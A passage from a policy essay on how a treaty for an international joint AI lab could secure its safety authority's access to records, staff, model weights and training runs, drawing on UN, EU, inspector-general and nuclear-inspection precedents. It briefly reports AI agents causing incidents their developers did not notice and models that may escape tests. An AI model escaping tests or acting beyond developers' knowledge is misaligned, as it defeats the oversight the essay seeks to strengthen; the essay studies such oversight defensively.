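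A joint lab will probably need some exception of this kind, because governments are unlikely to share weapons intelligence without one. The founders could make the formal procedure the only lawful way to refuse, so that a delay without a signed order counts as a breach. The lab's director should not be the person who signs, because she would be blocking an inquiry into her own project. Deciding what happens to the training run in the meantime is harder. If a member state can withhold the evidence while the run continues, it can in effect veto the halt. The treaty could require the lab to pause the affected part of the run until the authority has seen the evidence or the council has voted to go on without it.

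### What an access clause cannot protect

An access right is of little use if its holder can be dismissed for using it. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She did not order their reinstatement, partly because the president could have given the required notice and dismissed them again a month later.

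The dismissals did not change the access clause, so whoever took over each office had the same legal right to "all records", but would also know that the previous inspector general had been dismissed. An acting inspector general who hopes for a permanent appointment has even more reason to be careful about which records she demands. Congress had seen part of this problem in 2016, when it ordered a study of how prolonged vacancies under temporary heads affected the offices' work.

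The notice rule failed for much the same reason that "timely" was weak. The law specified what the president should do but not what would happen if he didn't. A joint lab's treaty could provide that a dismissal without the required notice has no effect, so that the head of the safety authority keeps her post and her login. It could also name her deputy as the automatic replacement, so that management couldn't leave the office empty during a dispute.

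The vote needed for a dismissal matters as much as the procedure. With the voting shares in Forethought's plan, a simple majority rule would let the United States alone dismiss an official who had halted a training run it wanted. A fixed term and a two-thirds vote for dismissal would be safer, provided they are in the constituent treaty, where the lab's board can't repeal them. Any halt the official has ordered should also stay in force after she is dismissed, since dismissing her would otherwise be the quickest way to restart the run.

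## Staff testimony before the UN's internal oversight office

A US inspector general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but a joint lab's immunity from national courts could leave its safety authority without that option. The authority would still need engineers to tell it things that aren't in any record, such as why a team dropped a test. The United Nations is also immune from national courts and relies on employment rules instead. Its Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits the organization and investigates misconduct, can question UN employees, and the UN can discipline those who refuse to answer.

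### A mandate without prior clearance

The UN General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) with resolution 48/218 B on 29 July 1994. Six weeks later, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali issued its working rules in a bulletin, *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994). OIOS works under the Secretary-General's authority, but it can open an investigation without prior clearance, and nobody may forbid it any action within its mandate. Its investigators have direct access to "all persons engaged in activities under the authority of the Organization", as well as to UN premises and records, and can demand whatever explanations they consider necessary. They also decide what is relevant, a question the US Inspector General Act leaves open.

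The bulletin is weaker on what happens after a refusal. The head of OIOS can demand that a manager comply, and the office's annual report must summarize every case in which someone refused it information or help. The Secretary-General has to pass that report to the Assembly unchanged, though he can add comments. A yearly report would come too late in a dispute over a live training run.

The head of OIOS serves a single five-year term, a limit that the UN General Assembly (2025) reaffirmed. The Secretary-General can remove her only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. If a joint lab gave the head of its safety authority a fixed term, it could also make that term non-renewable, since an official who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the people who make reappointments.

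A note at the end of the bulletin shows which paragraphs repeat the Assembly's resolution, including those on the five-year term, the limits on dismissal and the general authority to start investigations. To carry out the resolution, the Secretary-General added the sentences on prior clearance, access to people and records, and confidential reports. All of these rules rank below the UN's founding treaty, the Charter. The Secretary-General can't amend a resolution, but he can replace a bulletin, and this one replaced two from 1993. The equivalent at a joint lab would be a director who writes the rules for questioning his own staff, so the lab's treaty should include the right to question them without clearance.

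### How the UN compels an answer

UN Staff Rule 1.2(c) requires employees to report misconduct and to cooperate with authorized investigations, as UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, explains. Staff who break a rule can be disciplined or even dismissed, so the UN can pressure a witness who wants to keep her job without going to court. The pressure is much weaker on someone who already plans to leave, and a frontier AI engineer could probably find another job within weeks.

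The rule makes no exception for answers that would incriminate the witness. As worded, it could force an employee to choose between risking dismissal and giving prosecutors evidence against herself. Joint lab staff could face this choice often, because an engineer who describes a hidden training run may be admitting that she broke export or secrecy laws. The lab's founders could compel the answer but bar prosecutors from using it against her. US law has worked this way for public employees since *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use statements police officers had made under threat of dismissal. The authority would get the information it needs for a halt, and prosecutors could still bring a case on other evidence.

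UN officials are generally immune from national courts for what they say and do in their official role, though the Secretary-General can waive this immunity. It protects a witness from prosecution by the host state over what she tells investigators, but it also prevents a national court from ordering her to testify. At a joint lab, a director who held the power to waive immunity could expose an engineer to prosecution under the host state's secrecy laws after she had testified against his project. The governing council should hold that power instead, and the treaty could rule out any waiver for truthful statements to the safety authority.

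### People outside the duty

The bulletin entitles OIOS to question everyone who works under the UN's authority, but only staff can be disciplined. The table compares the ways to press a reluctant witness to testify with the coverage of the UN's 2005 policy against retaliation.

| Witness | How the UN can press her to answer | Covered by the 2005 retaliation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Discipline, up to dismissal | Yes |
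| Intern or UN volunteer | Ending the placement | Yes |
| Consultant or contractor | Ending the contract | Not listed |
| Official on loan who remains her government's employee | Asking the government to instruct her, or sending her home | Not listed |
| Former staff member | Little beyond a request | Not listed |

These gaps affect many people. In *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations*, Cronin and Afifi (2018) report that about 45% of the UN system's workforce are not staff. They wrote the review for the Joint Inspection Unit, which examines the whole UN system from outside the individual agencies. Fewer than half of the policies they reviewed protected the various groups of non-staff from retaliation, even though the UN can end their contracts more easily than those of staff.

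A joint lab would probably borrow many of its best people from companies and governments. Sending one of them home for refusing to testify is a poor sanction if her government wants her silent, because it removes the witness. The agreement under which a government lends an official could require the government to order her to answer questions and to leave her at the lab until she has. Contracts could also require people to answer questions after they leave, and the lab could enforce this by holding back part of their final pay for a year or two.

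### What protects a witness

Under the 1994 bulletin, anyone working for the UN can go directly to OIOS in confidence to report misconduct, mismanagement or waste, or to suggest an improvement. Only designated officials may receive these reports, and leaking one is misconduct. OIOS can reveal the person's identity only if legal or disciplinary proceedings require it and the person consents, unless they knowingly or recklessly made a false report. The same protection applies to someone who answers investigators' questions. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo Research must involve the company if an employee who is not an approved interviewee approaches it.

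Confidentiality often fails because colleagues can guess who talked. The second protection is the ban on retaliation. The 2005 policy defined retaliation as any harmful action that someone recommends, threatens or takes because a person reported misconduct or cooperated with an investigation, and it classed retaliation as misconduct. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2014) quotes the policy at length.

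A complaint went first to the Ethics Office, which reports to the Secretary-General. The office assessed whether the complainant had done something the policy protected, and whether there was a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence on first reading, that this had contributed to the harm. If so, OIOS investigated. In the meantime, the Ethics Office could recommend suspending the action, moving the complainant or putting her on paid leave. After the investigation, it could recommend reinstatement, but managers and ultimately the Secretary-General decided.

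The burden of proof was the strongest part of the policy. Suppose an employee speaks to investigators and loses her post a month later. Once she has a prima facie case, management has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have cut the post anyway. A budget plan from before she spoke would be good evidence, while a memo written the week after would be worth little. A joint lab should adopt the same rule, because most of the evidence of management's motives is in management's own files.

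The policy protected people who reported a breach of the UN's rules. A similar policy would leave a large gap at an AI lab, where an engineer may believe that a run is becoming dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules. Nearly a quarter of the personnel cases that Cronin and Afifi studied were, or began as, disagreements over policy or procedure. All of those complainants suffered severe retaliation, and the policies could do little for them because disagreement alone is not a report of misconduct. An engineer who answered the authority's questions would be covered for cooperating with an investigation, but one who volunteered a concern might not be. The lab's rule should therefore cover any honest safety concern that staff bring to the authority.

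### The Joint Inspection Unit's figures

Cronin and Afifi rated 23 retaliation policies, covering 28 UN organizations, on 22 indicators. No policy fully met all of them, and they rated only 58.3% of the indicators as fully met. In their survey of staff across the system, about 45% of respondents said they had witnessed or known of misconduct in the past five years, and 47% of those had reported it. The review cites an international survey that found a median reporting rate of 59% among public and private employees.

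Job security seems to make witnesses more likely to report misconduct. Among those with permanent or continuing contracts, 51.3% had reported the misconduct, compared with 39.3% of those on temporary contracts. Fewer than 5% of those who reported did so anonymously. Among respondents, 60.4% either thought that reporting a superior would affect their career or appraisal, or weren't sure whether it would.

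Of the people who had reported misconduct or taken part in an oversight activity, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation for it. Only 40% of that group reported the retaliation, and about a quarter of those who did went to an ethics office, which was supposed to protect them. If people described their experience accurately, an organization that judged its treatment of witnesses by its ethics office's caseload would miss about nine-tenths of the retaliation cases.

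The formal complaints rarely succeeded. From 2012 to 2016, 18 organizations received 278 complaints of retaliation. The reviewers counted 62 prima facie cases, and investigators confirmed retaliation in 20, or 7% of all complaints. Many of the complaints may have been weak, so the low rate doesn't by itself show that the system failed. But Cronin and Afifi found "outright disregard" for the burden of proof in some organizations. Complainants also won 66% of the retaliation-related cases at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, all from organizations without an independent appeals mechanism. That figure probably overstates how often the organizations were wrong, since people with good cases are more likely to go to a tribunal.

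These counts end before January 2017, when the UN Secretariat replaced its 2005 policy with *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017). It revised the new policy that November. The counts are therefore better evidence of how such a policy can fail than of how the UN treats witnesses now.

### The Wasserstrom case

James Wasserstrom, on assignment from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), ran a small office in the UN mission in Kosovo that coordinated oversight of publicly owned companies, such as the electricity utility and the airport. By spring 2007, he was telling OIOS about what he saw as improper political control of the companies. He also passed on rumors that local politicians and senior UN officials were involved in kickbacks on a planned power plant. The tribunals that later heard his case did not decide whether the rumors were true.

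In May 2007, the mission told him that his assignment would end on 30 June, and he learned that his office would close. He then signed a contract to work for two of the companies he had been overseeing, without asking for advice on whether this was a conflict of interest. The mission opened an investigation. Border police stopped his car and took his passport, and investigators searched his car and home. The mission sealed his office and put up posters with his photograph to keep him out.

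Wasserstrom complained to the Ethics Office on 3 June. In July it found a prima facie case of retaliation and referred the matter to OIOS, which reported in April 2008. The investigators thought some of the measures were excessive but found "no evidence" that they were retaliatory. They also concluded that the mission had decided to close Wasserstrom's office before he cooperated with OIOS. The Ethics Office accepted the report and closed the complaint within two weeks.

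He challenged the decision before the UN Dispute Tribunal, the court of first instance for UN staff. In *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2012), Judge Goolam Meeran found that the Ethics Office had made two mistakes. It had let OIOS apply the wrong test, which was whether there was evidence of retaliation instead of whether management had proved that it would have acted the same way regardless. The Ethics Office's director had also read the 22-page report but not the interviews attached to it.

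In the OIOS interviews, the mission's chief international judge denied having issued a search warrant, which conflicted with the legal adviser's account. Several witnesses said that a conflict of interest was an administrative matter and did not justify the way Wasserstrom was treated. The legal adviser had also reported Wasserstrom's behavior to the prosecutor's office, although senior staff were immune from prosecution unless the Secretary-General waived their immunity. The witnesses cooperated and OIOS recorded their testimony, but the official who decided the case never read it. Anyone who reviews a halt at a joint lab should have to read the interviews as well as the summary.

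Wasserstrom asked for up to $3.13 million. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2013) awarded him $50,000 for distress and humiliation. Judge Meeran inferred that the searches and other harsh measures were retaliatory because nobody had explained them satisfactorily. He found too little evidence that the closure of the office was retaliatory. He also rejected the claim for lost earnings because it concerned Wasserstrom's departure from UNDP, which was not a party to the case. A researcher on loan to a joint lab could likewise lose her job with her home employer and find that the lab was not responsible. The loan agreement should make one of the two employers liable for retaliation by either.

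The judge added $15,000 in costs because the Secretary-General's lawyers had repeatedly refused orders to hand over the full OIOS report. They argued that a party could keep a document secret if it accepted that the tribunal might then assume the worst about its contents. According to Wasserstrom's lawyer, more than eight months passed between the first order, in February 2010, and the order that released the supporting documents. Having to pay $15,000 would not deter a lab that wanted to keep a training run going.

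In June 2014, the Appeals Tribunal reversed the ruling by two votes to one and cancelled the $50,000, but all three judges upheld the costs. The majority held that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, so its conclusions had no direct legal consequences and staff could not challenge them in court. Wasserstrom could have challenged the closure of his office and the searches directly, but he had not first asked for the internal review that the rules required.

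Judge Mary Faherty dissented. She argued that the finding of no retaliation had a direct consequence for his employment, because it ended his complaint and any chance of the remedies the policy offered. She also read the policy as making the internal review optional, because it said a person "may" use other procedures.

The majority's view follows from the text of the policy, which gave the Ethics Office only the power to recommend, but Faherty describes the practical effect better. A recommendation in the complainant's favor could have led to compensation or reinstatement, while a mistaken finding against him left him with nothing to appeal. The evidence on retaliation is mixed. The plan to close his office went back at least to October 2006, months before his reports to OIOS. His new contract also gave the mission a legitimate reason to investigate, but neither fact explains the posters.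 Seven years after he complained, the Appeals Tribunal disposed of the case without deciding whether anyone had retaliated against him.

The tribunals have since applied the same reasoning. In *2014-UNAT-475, Gehr*, the UN Appeals Tribunal treated a finding of no prima facie case as a recommendation without legal effect. In 2015 the Dispute Tribunal refused to hear a retaliation case from within OIOS, more than five years after the original complaints (UN Dispute Tribunal, 2015). Cronin and Afifi recommended that organizations create an outside appeal against findings of no prima facie case if they lack one. A joint lab could go further by making its ethics office's decisions binding and letting either side appeal to an outside arbitrator. It would also need a separate investigator for complaints against the safety authority, including any from the authority's own staff.

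### Confidential testimony and a halt that needs reasons

A safety authority that stops a training run has to explain why, and the explanation can expose a witness. Suppose an engineer reveals that her team agreed, in a meeting of five people, to leave its most alarming test result out of a report. A halt order that mentions the meeting would narrow the search for the source to those five. The UN bulletin lets OIOS use confidential statements in its reports as long as nothing identifies the source "directly or indirectly". On a strict reading of that rule, the order could not mention the meeting.

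The authority can usually treat the statement as a lead and base the halt on other evidence. In this example, it could rerun the missing test on the same checkpoint and cite only the new result in the order. It could also look for the original result in its own copy of the logs, so nobody at the lab would know what it was searching for. If it had to request files, it could ask several teams for all their test results from the same month.

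Interviews need similar care. If inspectors speak to one engineer on Monday and the authority stops the run on Tuesday, her managers will conclude that she was the source. To avoid this, the authority could hold regular private interviews with everyone on the project, including people it expects to know nothing, and ask them all the same questions. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq also sought private interviews, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why staff might want them. A second witness strengthens the case only if she saw the events herself, because two engineers who heard the story from the same colleague are in effect one source.

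Some statements can't be corroborated in time, for example if a manager gave an instruction aloud and nobody wrote it down. Under the UN bulletin, a witness who refuses to be named can keep her identity out of a disciplinary case, which may then fail. That risk is reasonable when someone's career is at stake, since an accused manager needs to know enough to defend himself. The UN General Assembly was worried enough about this in 1999 to ask for investigation rules that would ensure fairness and prevent abuse.

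Halting a training run punishes nobody, and the lab can resume from a checkpoint if the authority is wrong, so the authority could act on weaker evidence than it would need to discipline someone. One confidential statement might justify a 72-hour pause, while a longer halt would require a record, a repeated test or an independent second witness. A malicious employee could then delay training by three days. Under UN rules, a knowingly false report is misconduct and loses its confidentiality. The same rule would discourage malicious reports without punishing honest mistakes.

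If management contested the halt, an arbitrator could read the full interview and question the witness in private. Management's lawyers would object that they could not test evidence they had not seen. Wasserstrom's case gives them some support, because the contradictions in the OIOS interviews mattered only once a judge had read them. British courts deal with a similar problem in national security cases by appointing a special advocate, a vetted lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it, so in an AI case he may miss an innocent explanation that any engineer on the team could have given. The arbitrator could reduce this risk by preparing his questions with technical staff from outside the project.

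## Treaty text and secondary rules in the European Union

An arbitrator can enforce only the access that a written rule grants, and some rules are much easier to change than others. For example, the UN Secretary-General can replace the bulletin that lets investigators question staff without clearance. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when changing it takes more than an ordinary vote.

The European Union has written access rights into several kinds of text, some harder to change than others. Its treaties change only if every member state agrees. Regulations rank below the treaties, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, can usually pass them without unanimity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, fills in technical details through implementing acts, and voluntary codes cover some of the rest.

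### Nuclear inspectors under the Euratom Treaty

Six European states signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957 to build a common nuclear industry. Inspectors under the treaty check that operators use nuclear material only as they have declared. Under Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), inspectors "shall at all times have access to all places and data and to all ..." whose jobs involve the material or equipment under inspection. This covers contractors and borrowed experts as well as employees.

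The Commission must consult a state before it sends a particular inspector there for the first time, but that one consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The state can have its own officials accompany the inspector as long as they don't cause delay. If someone opposes the inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterward. Once an order is issued, the state's authorities must give the inspectors access.

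A joint lab could copy most of this arrangement. The court is part of the treaty system, so the procedure would work even if the lab were immune from the jurisdiction of national courts. Most disputes over a training run in progress would probably be handled through the emergency order.

If inspectors report a breach, Article 82 lets the Commission set the state a deadline and then go to the Court without the preliminary steps that EU law normally requires. The Commission set the United Kingdom such a deadline in 2004 over an old storage pond at Sellafield. Inspectors had the legal right to inspect the pond, but radiation and murky water made it hard for them to verify the nuclear material in it. The same could happen at an AI lab if its engineers built storage that nobody could search. The lab's treaty should therefore oblige it to build systems that inspectors can use.

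The treaty leaves the technical detail to secondary rules. It requires operators to keep records, but a regulation written by the Commission and approved by the Council specifies which ones. The Commission has rewritten that regulation several times without needing an amendment to Article 81.

The main gap is in Article 84, which bars inspectors from checking material that a state is specially processing for defense, or that it has processed and then stored in a military establishment. The exception depends on the material's stage of processing and location, so a state can't exempt a civilian stockpile just by calling it strategic.

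The same exception would work less well for AI. When uranium moves to a military program, the civilian accounts show that it has gone. A government could copy a model for military use without changing the accounts, because the original would stay in place. If the members of a joint lab insisted on a defense exception, the treaty could at least require them to register each copy and let the safety authority confirm that it was not trained further.

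### The Court of Auditors and the central bank

The European Court of Auditors checks how the EU manages its money. Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges other EU institutions to give it any document it needs for its work. But the statute of the European Central Bank (ECB) limits that article to examinations of the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management. The statute is a protocol to the treaties and has the same legal force, so the auditors can't argue that Article 287 outranks it.

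This limit became more important in November 2014, when the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. The regulation that gave it this job required the auditors to take supervision into account when they examined efficiency, but a regulation can't widen a treaty-level clause. An auditor who wants to know whether supervisors handled a failing bank well needs to read their files on that bank, and the ECB would not always provide them.

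By January 2019, the auditors were saying that the ECB had refused them crucial documents three times, according to Bloomberg News' *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access* (2019). Their president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, said they were "not seeking to audit monetary policy" but needed full powers to audit banking supervision because bank failures put public money at risk. *European Central Bank must allow full scrutiny of banking supervision* reports that talks with the ECB had made little progress, so the auditors asked the EU's legislators to intervene.

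The two institutions settled the matter themselves that August. The European Central Bank's *ECB and ECA agree Memorandum of Understanding* (2019) describes arrangements that let the auditors obtain all the documents they need to audit banking supervision. The auditors see sensitive files on individual banks in a controlled environment. This managed access seems to have met the central bank's legitimate concern about secrecy while giving the auditors most of what they wanted.

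The memorandum did not change the statute, however, so a future ECB leadership could again cite the words "operational efficiency" to withhold files. The auditors can reasonably reply that nobody can judge how efficiently the bank manages supervision without seeing some of that supervision. No court has decided between these readings, and removing the limit would require a treaty change.

The founders of a joint lab could make a similar mistake if their treaty gave the safety authority access to "models intended for release", which might seem adequate when they wrote it. If the lab later used its most capable models only internally, management could refuse to show them to the authority, and a single member state could block the amendment needed to include them.

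Article 287 has a better rule for the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. An agreement among the auditors, the bank and the Commission sets out the auditors' access to information about the EU money the bank manages. If there is no agreement, the auditors still get the information they need to audit that money, so the bank can't block them by dragging out the negotiations.

### When the central bank claimed independence

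The ECB had already lost one dispute over access. In 1999, Parliament and the Council passed a regulation that gave OLAF, the EU's new anti-fraud office, immediate and unannounced access to the information and premises of EU institutions. That October, the ECB assigned fraud investigations to its own internal auditors instead. It argued that the treaty guaranteed its independence and that its money was separate from the EU budget.

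The Commission sued in January 2000. The court held that the regulation applied to the ECB and annulled the ECB's decision (European Court of Justice, *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank*, 2003). It accepted that the ECB was independent in its own tasks, but found that the ECB had not shown how fraud investigations would interfere with them. The court ruled the same way on the Investment Bank that day, holding that independence did not exempt the bank from every rule of EU law (European Court of Justice, *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Commission v EIB, Case 15/00*, 2003).

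An ordinary regulation could subject the ECB to fraud investigations in this case because the treaties protected the bank's independence in general terms and did not mention such investigations. The statute did mention audits and limited them, so the later regulation on bank supervision could do little to extend the Court of Auditors' access. The drafters of a joint lab's treaty should therefore be especially careful with limits on access, because secondary rules can later add a right the drafters forgot but can't remove a limit in the treaty.

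It also helped that Parliament and the Council wrote the anti-fraud regulation, so the ECB's board could not repeal it. A joint lab might have no legislature above it, in which case its governing council, rather than the director or a management board, would have to make the rules on access.

The case took three and a half years. A lab that could refuse access for that long would have finished the disputed model and probably several successors.

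### What the AI Act leaves to other texts

The AI Act of 2024 is an EU regulation, so Parliament and the Council can amend it without a treaty change. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the models themselves. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the office can evaluate a model either to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU or to judge whether a company is complying when the documents are not enough. It must first consult a board of member state representatives, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

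| Text | Access it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and information about compliance | Parliament and the Council |
| Article 92 | Models, through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" | Parliament and the Council |
| Implementing regulation | Weights, hosting systems, changes to a model's internal state, anything employees can access | The Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states |
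| Code of Practice | Information and resources for the company's own risk staff | The AI Office, through a new round of drafting |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains most of the detail an evaluator would care about. It allows access ranging from black-box to white-box, up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". A company may not impose technical limits that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so a company cannot meet the access requirement with an interface too slow to use. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are looking at. A joint lab would do better to keep those logs and send them to its separate security office.

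Companies can comment on the independence of the experts the Commission appoints, but they can't veto them. When the Commission is considering a fine, it can require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document and describe what it has blacked out. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. These confidentiality rules would be a good model for limiting a joint lab's right to redact.

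The Commission adopted these rules two years after the Act, which mentions APIs and source code but not weights. Because Article 92 also includes a general phrase about "technical means", the Commission could add weights without amending the Act. But an implementing act may only carry out the regulation it is based on, so a company could argue in court that weights, or another item on the list, go beyond what Parliament and the Council authorized. The general phrase makes that argument fairly weak for weights. The argument might be stronger against the Commission's claim to an emergency power to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

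Neither article gives the Commission a right to interview staff or provides for a rapid court order like Euratom's. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expected to earn more than that from finishing a model might accept the fine.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, contains the rule closest to an internal safety authority's access right. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking the most serious risks. Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. The company's own management bodies oversee this, so they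 largely decide what is appropriate. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show that it complies another way.

### What the Commission has used since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

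KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman reminded companies that the Commission could also evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them. But its next publicly known step was to send further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents their agents had caused, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices since.

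Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A regulator that relies on company reports will miss any incident the company hasn't noticed.

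The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by late November. The signatories of an open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to become better able to verify what companies claim about their computing use and test results. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and under the Act it is expected to check compliance by asking for documents first. Still, about ten weeks passed between the first requests and the follow-up questions, which is most of a 90-day training run.

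The Commission may also have no right to examine a training run. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

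The experts' reading seems to fit the text better, since a model that breaks out of a test has not been offered to anyone. Even on the official's reading, the Commission would gain access only after an escape. The implementing regulation's detailed list of weights and hosting systems can't extend the Act to a period the Act excludes. A joint lab's treaty would need to state expressly that the safety authority's remit covers training, internal use and testing.

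### Protecting a right while keeping it up to date

The simplest way to combine the two levels is to put a general right in the treaty and the technical list in an annex. The treaty could entitle the safety authority to see and test anything the lab holds that affects how a model behaves or what people know about its risks. The annex would list items such as checkpoints, reinforcement learning tasks and agent transcripts, and the governing council could update it without ratification by the members. The treaty should state that the list only gives examples, or the lab's lawyers will argue that the authority has no right to anything missing from it. Any exceptions should be in the treaty itself and name the safety authority, as US law has required for inspectors general since 2016.

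The council could then weaken the annex unless the treaty made cuts harder than additions. A supermajority rule is the obvious protection, but its strength depends on how votes are distributed among members. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, so under a two-thirds rule it could cut an access right if members holding another 15% agreed. A three-quarters rule would raise that to 23%. The United States is also the most likely host state and may have the most reason to want a cut.

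Counting states as well as votes would help prevent a few large countries from deciding alone. For example, most EU Council decisions need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A joint lab could require three-quarters of the votes and two-thirds of the member states to cut anything from the annex, but only a simple majority to add to it.

One-way amendment is stricter. The council could add access rights to the annex, but only a treaty amendment could remove them. The AI Act has a milder version, under which the Commission may remove a use of AI from the list of high-risk uses only if the removal does not reduce overall protection. A strict one-way rule would lock in mistakes. If an interface that the annex required turned out to have a security flaw, the lab would have to keep it open or break the treaty. The treaty could therefore let the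 council suspend an item for 30 days, renewable only with the authority's consent.

Under either rule, people will disagree about what counts as a cut in access. Suppose the council replaced the authority's own copies of checkpoints with an interface for reading activations from the lab's copies. Management would call this a more secure form of the same access, but the authority could no longer fine-tune a model without the lab's help.

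Somebody outside the lab has to decide such questions, so the treaty needs a tribunal that can annul the council's rules as well as order the lab to grant access. The authority should be able to bring a case itself, because in the anti-fraud dispute OLAF depended on the Commission to sue. The old access right should also remain in force until the tribunal rules. Otherwise, a council that wanted a particular model finished could unlawfully restrict it and lose the case only after the training run had ended.

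## Inspecting secret centrifuge plants

A tribunal can order a lab to admit inspectors, but a member state may have an honest reason for keeping them out. For example, the state might have contributed a training algorithm that its partners are not allowed to see. Nuclear inspectors met this problem at a uranium enrichment plant in Almelo, the Netherlands. In an oral history published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, a former official recalls that one of his inspectors asked to enter the plant and was refused.

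The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear plants in most countries. The Euratom Treaty's broad access clause covers only Euratom's own inspectors, not the IAEA's. The IAEA had to confirm that Almelo made reactor fuel and no weapons-grade uranium. But the states that owned the technology did not want outsiders to learn how to build the centrifuges, since anyone who could build them might make a bomb.

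### What the inspectors had to find out

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Inspectors call uranium at 20% or above "highly enriched". A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235.

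A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. In an example from an Oak Ridge National Laboratory training manual, one machine raises the concentration of uranium-235 from 0.71% to 0.87%. The example plant therefore connects 7,896 centrifuges in 11 stages, an arrangement called a cascade, to reach nearly 3%. With different piping, the same machines could produce weapons-grade uranium. Hunt warns in *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants* that a commercial plant could quickly make enough for a bomb, so inspectors need to detect this promptly.

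The valuable secrets are inside the centrifuge. Its output depends on the length and speed of its rotor, and the speed depends on the strength of the rotor material. Balancing the rotor and designing its bearings are also difficult.

Inspectors who stayed outside the cascade halls could weigh the uranium going in and out, but they couldn't rule out that someone was enriching part of it much further. Entering the halls wasn't enough either, because the centrifuges in a cascade look identical and nobody can see how enriched the gas is. The inspectors needed to take a measurement there that revealed as little as possible about the machines.

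### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

In November 1980, six states with centrifuge technology (the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a negotiation with the IAEA and Euratom. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the aim as effective safeguards that would protect sensitive information and limit the burden on operators.

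In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, the American team of Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a planned plant in Ohio, and reduced them to ten candidates. These ranged from letting inspectors carry detectors through the halls to keeping the inspectors out almost entirely. For instance, detectors could take measurements through openings in the wall, or plant staff could take readings with the inspectors' sealed instruments.

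If plant staff took the readings, the inspectors would need to know where the staff had taken the instrument. One idea was for an employee to carry a video camera as well. Gordon and colleagues judged this impractical because the plant would control both the camera and the detector, and could misrepresent what the detector was measuring. They preferred cameras in fixed positions, whose view the inspectors could check.

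The partners at Almelo found it hard to agree even among themselves. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would settle terms for the plant on their own. The project was meant to be a technical forum, but political compromise largely decided whether inspectors could enter the halls, according to a seminar notice from Harvard's Belfer Center.

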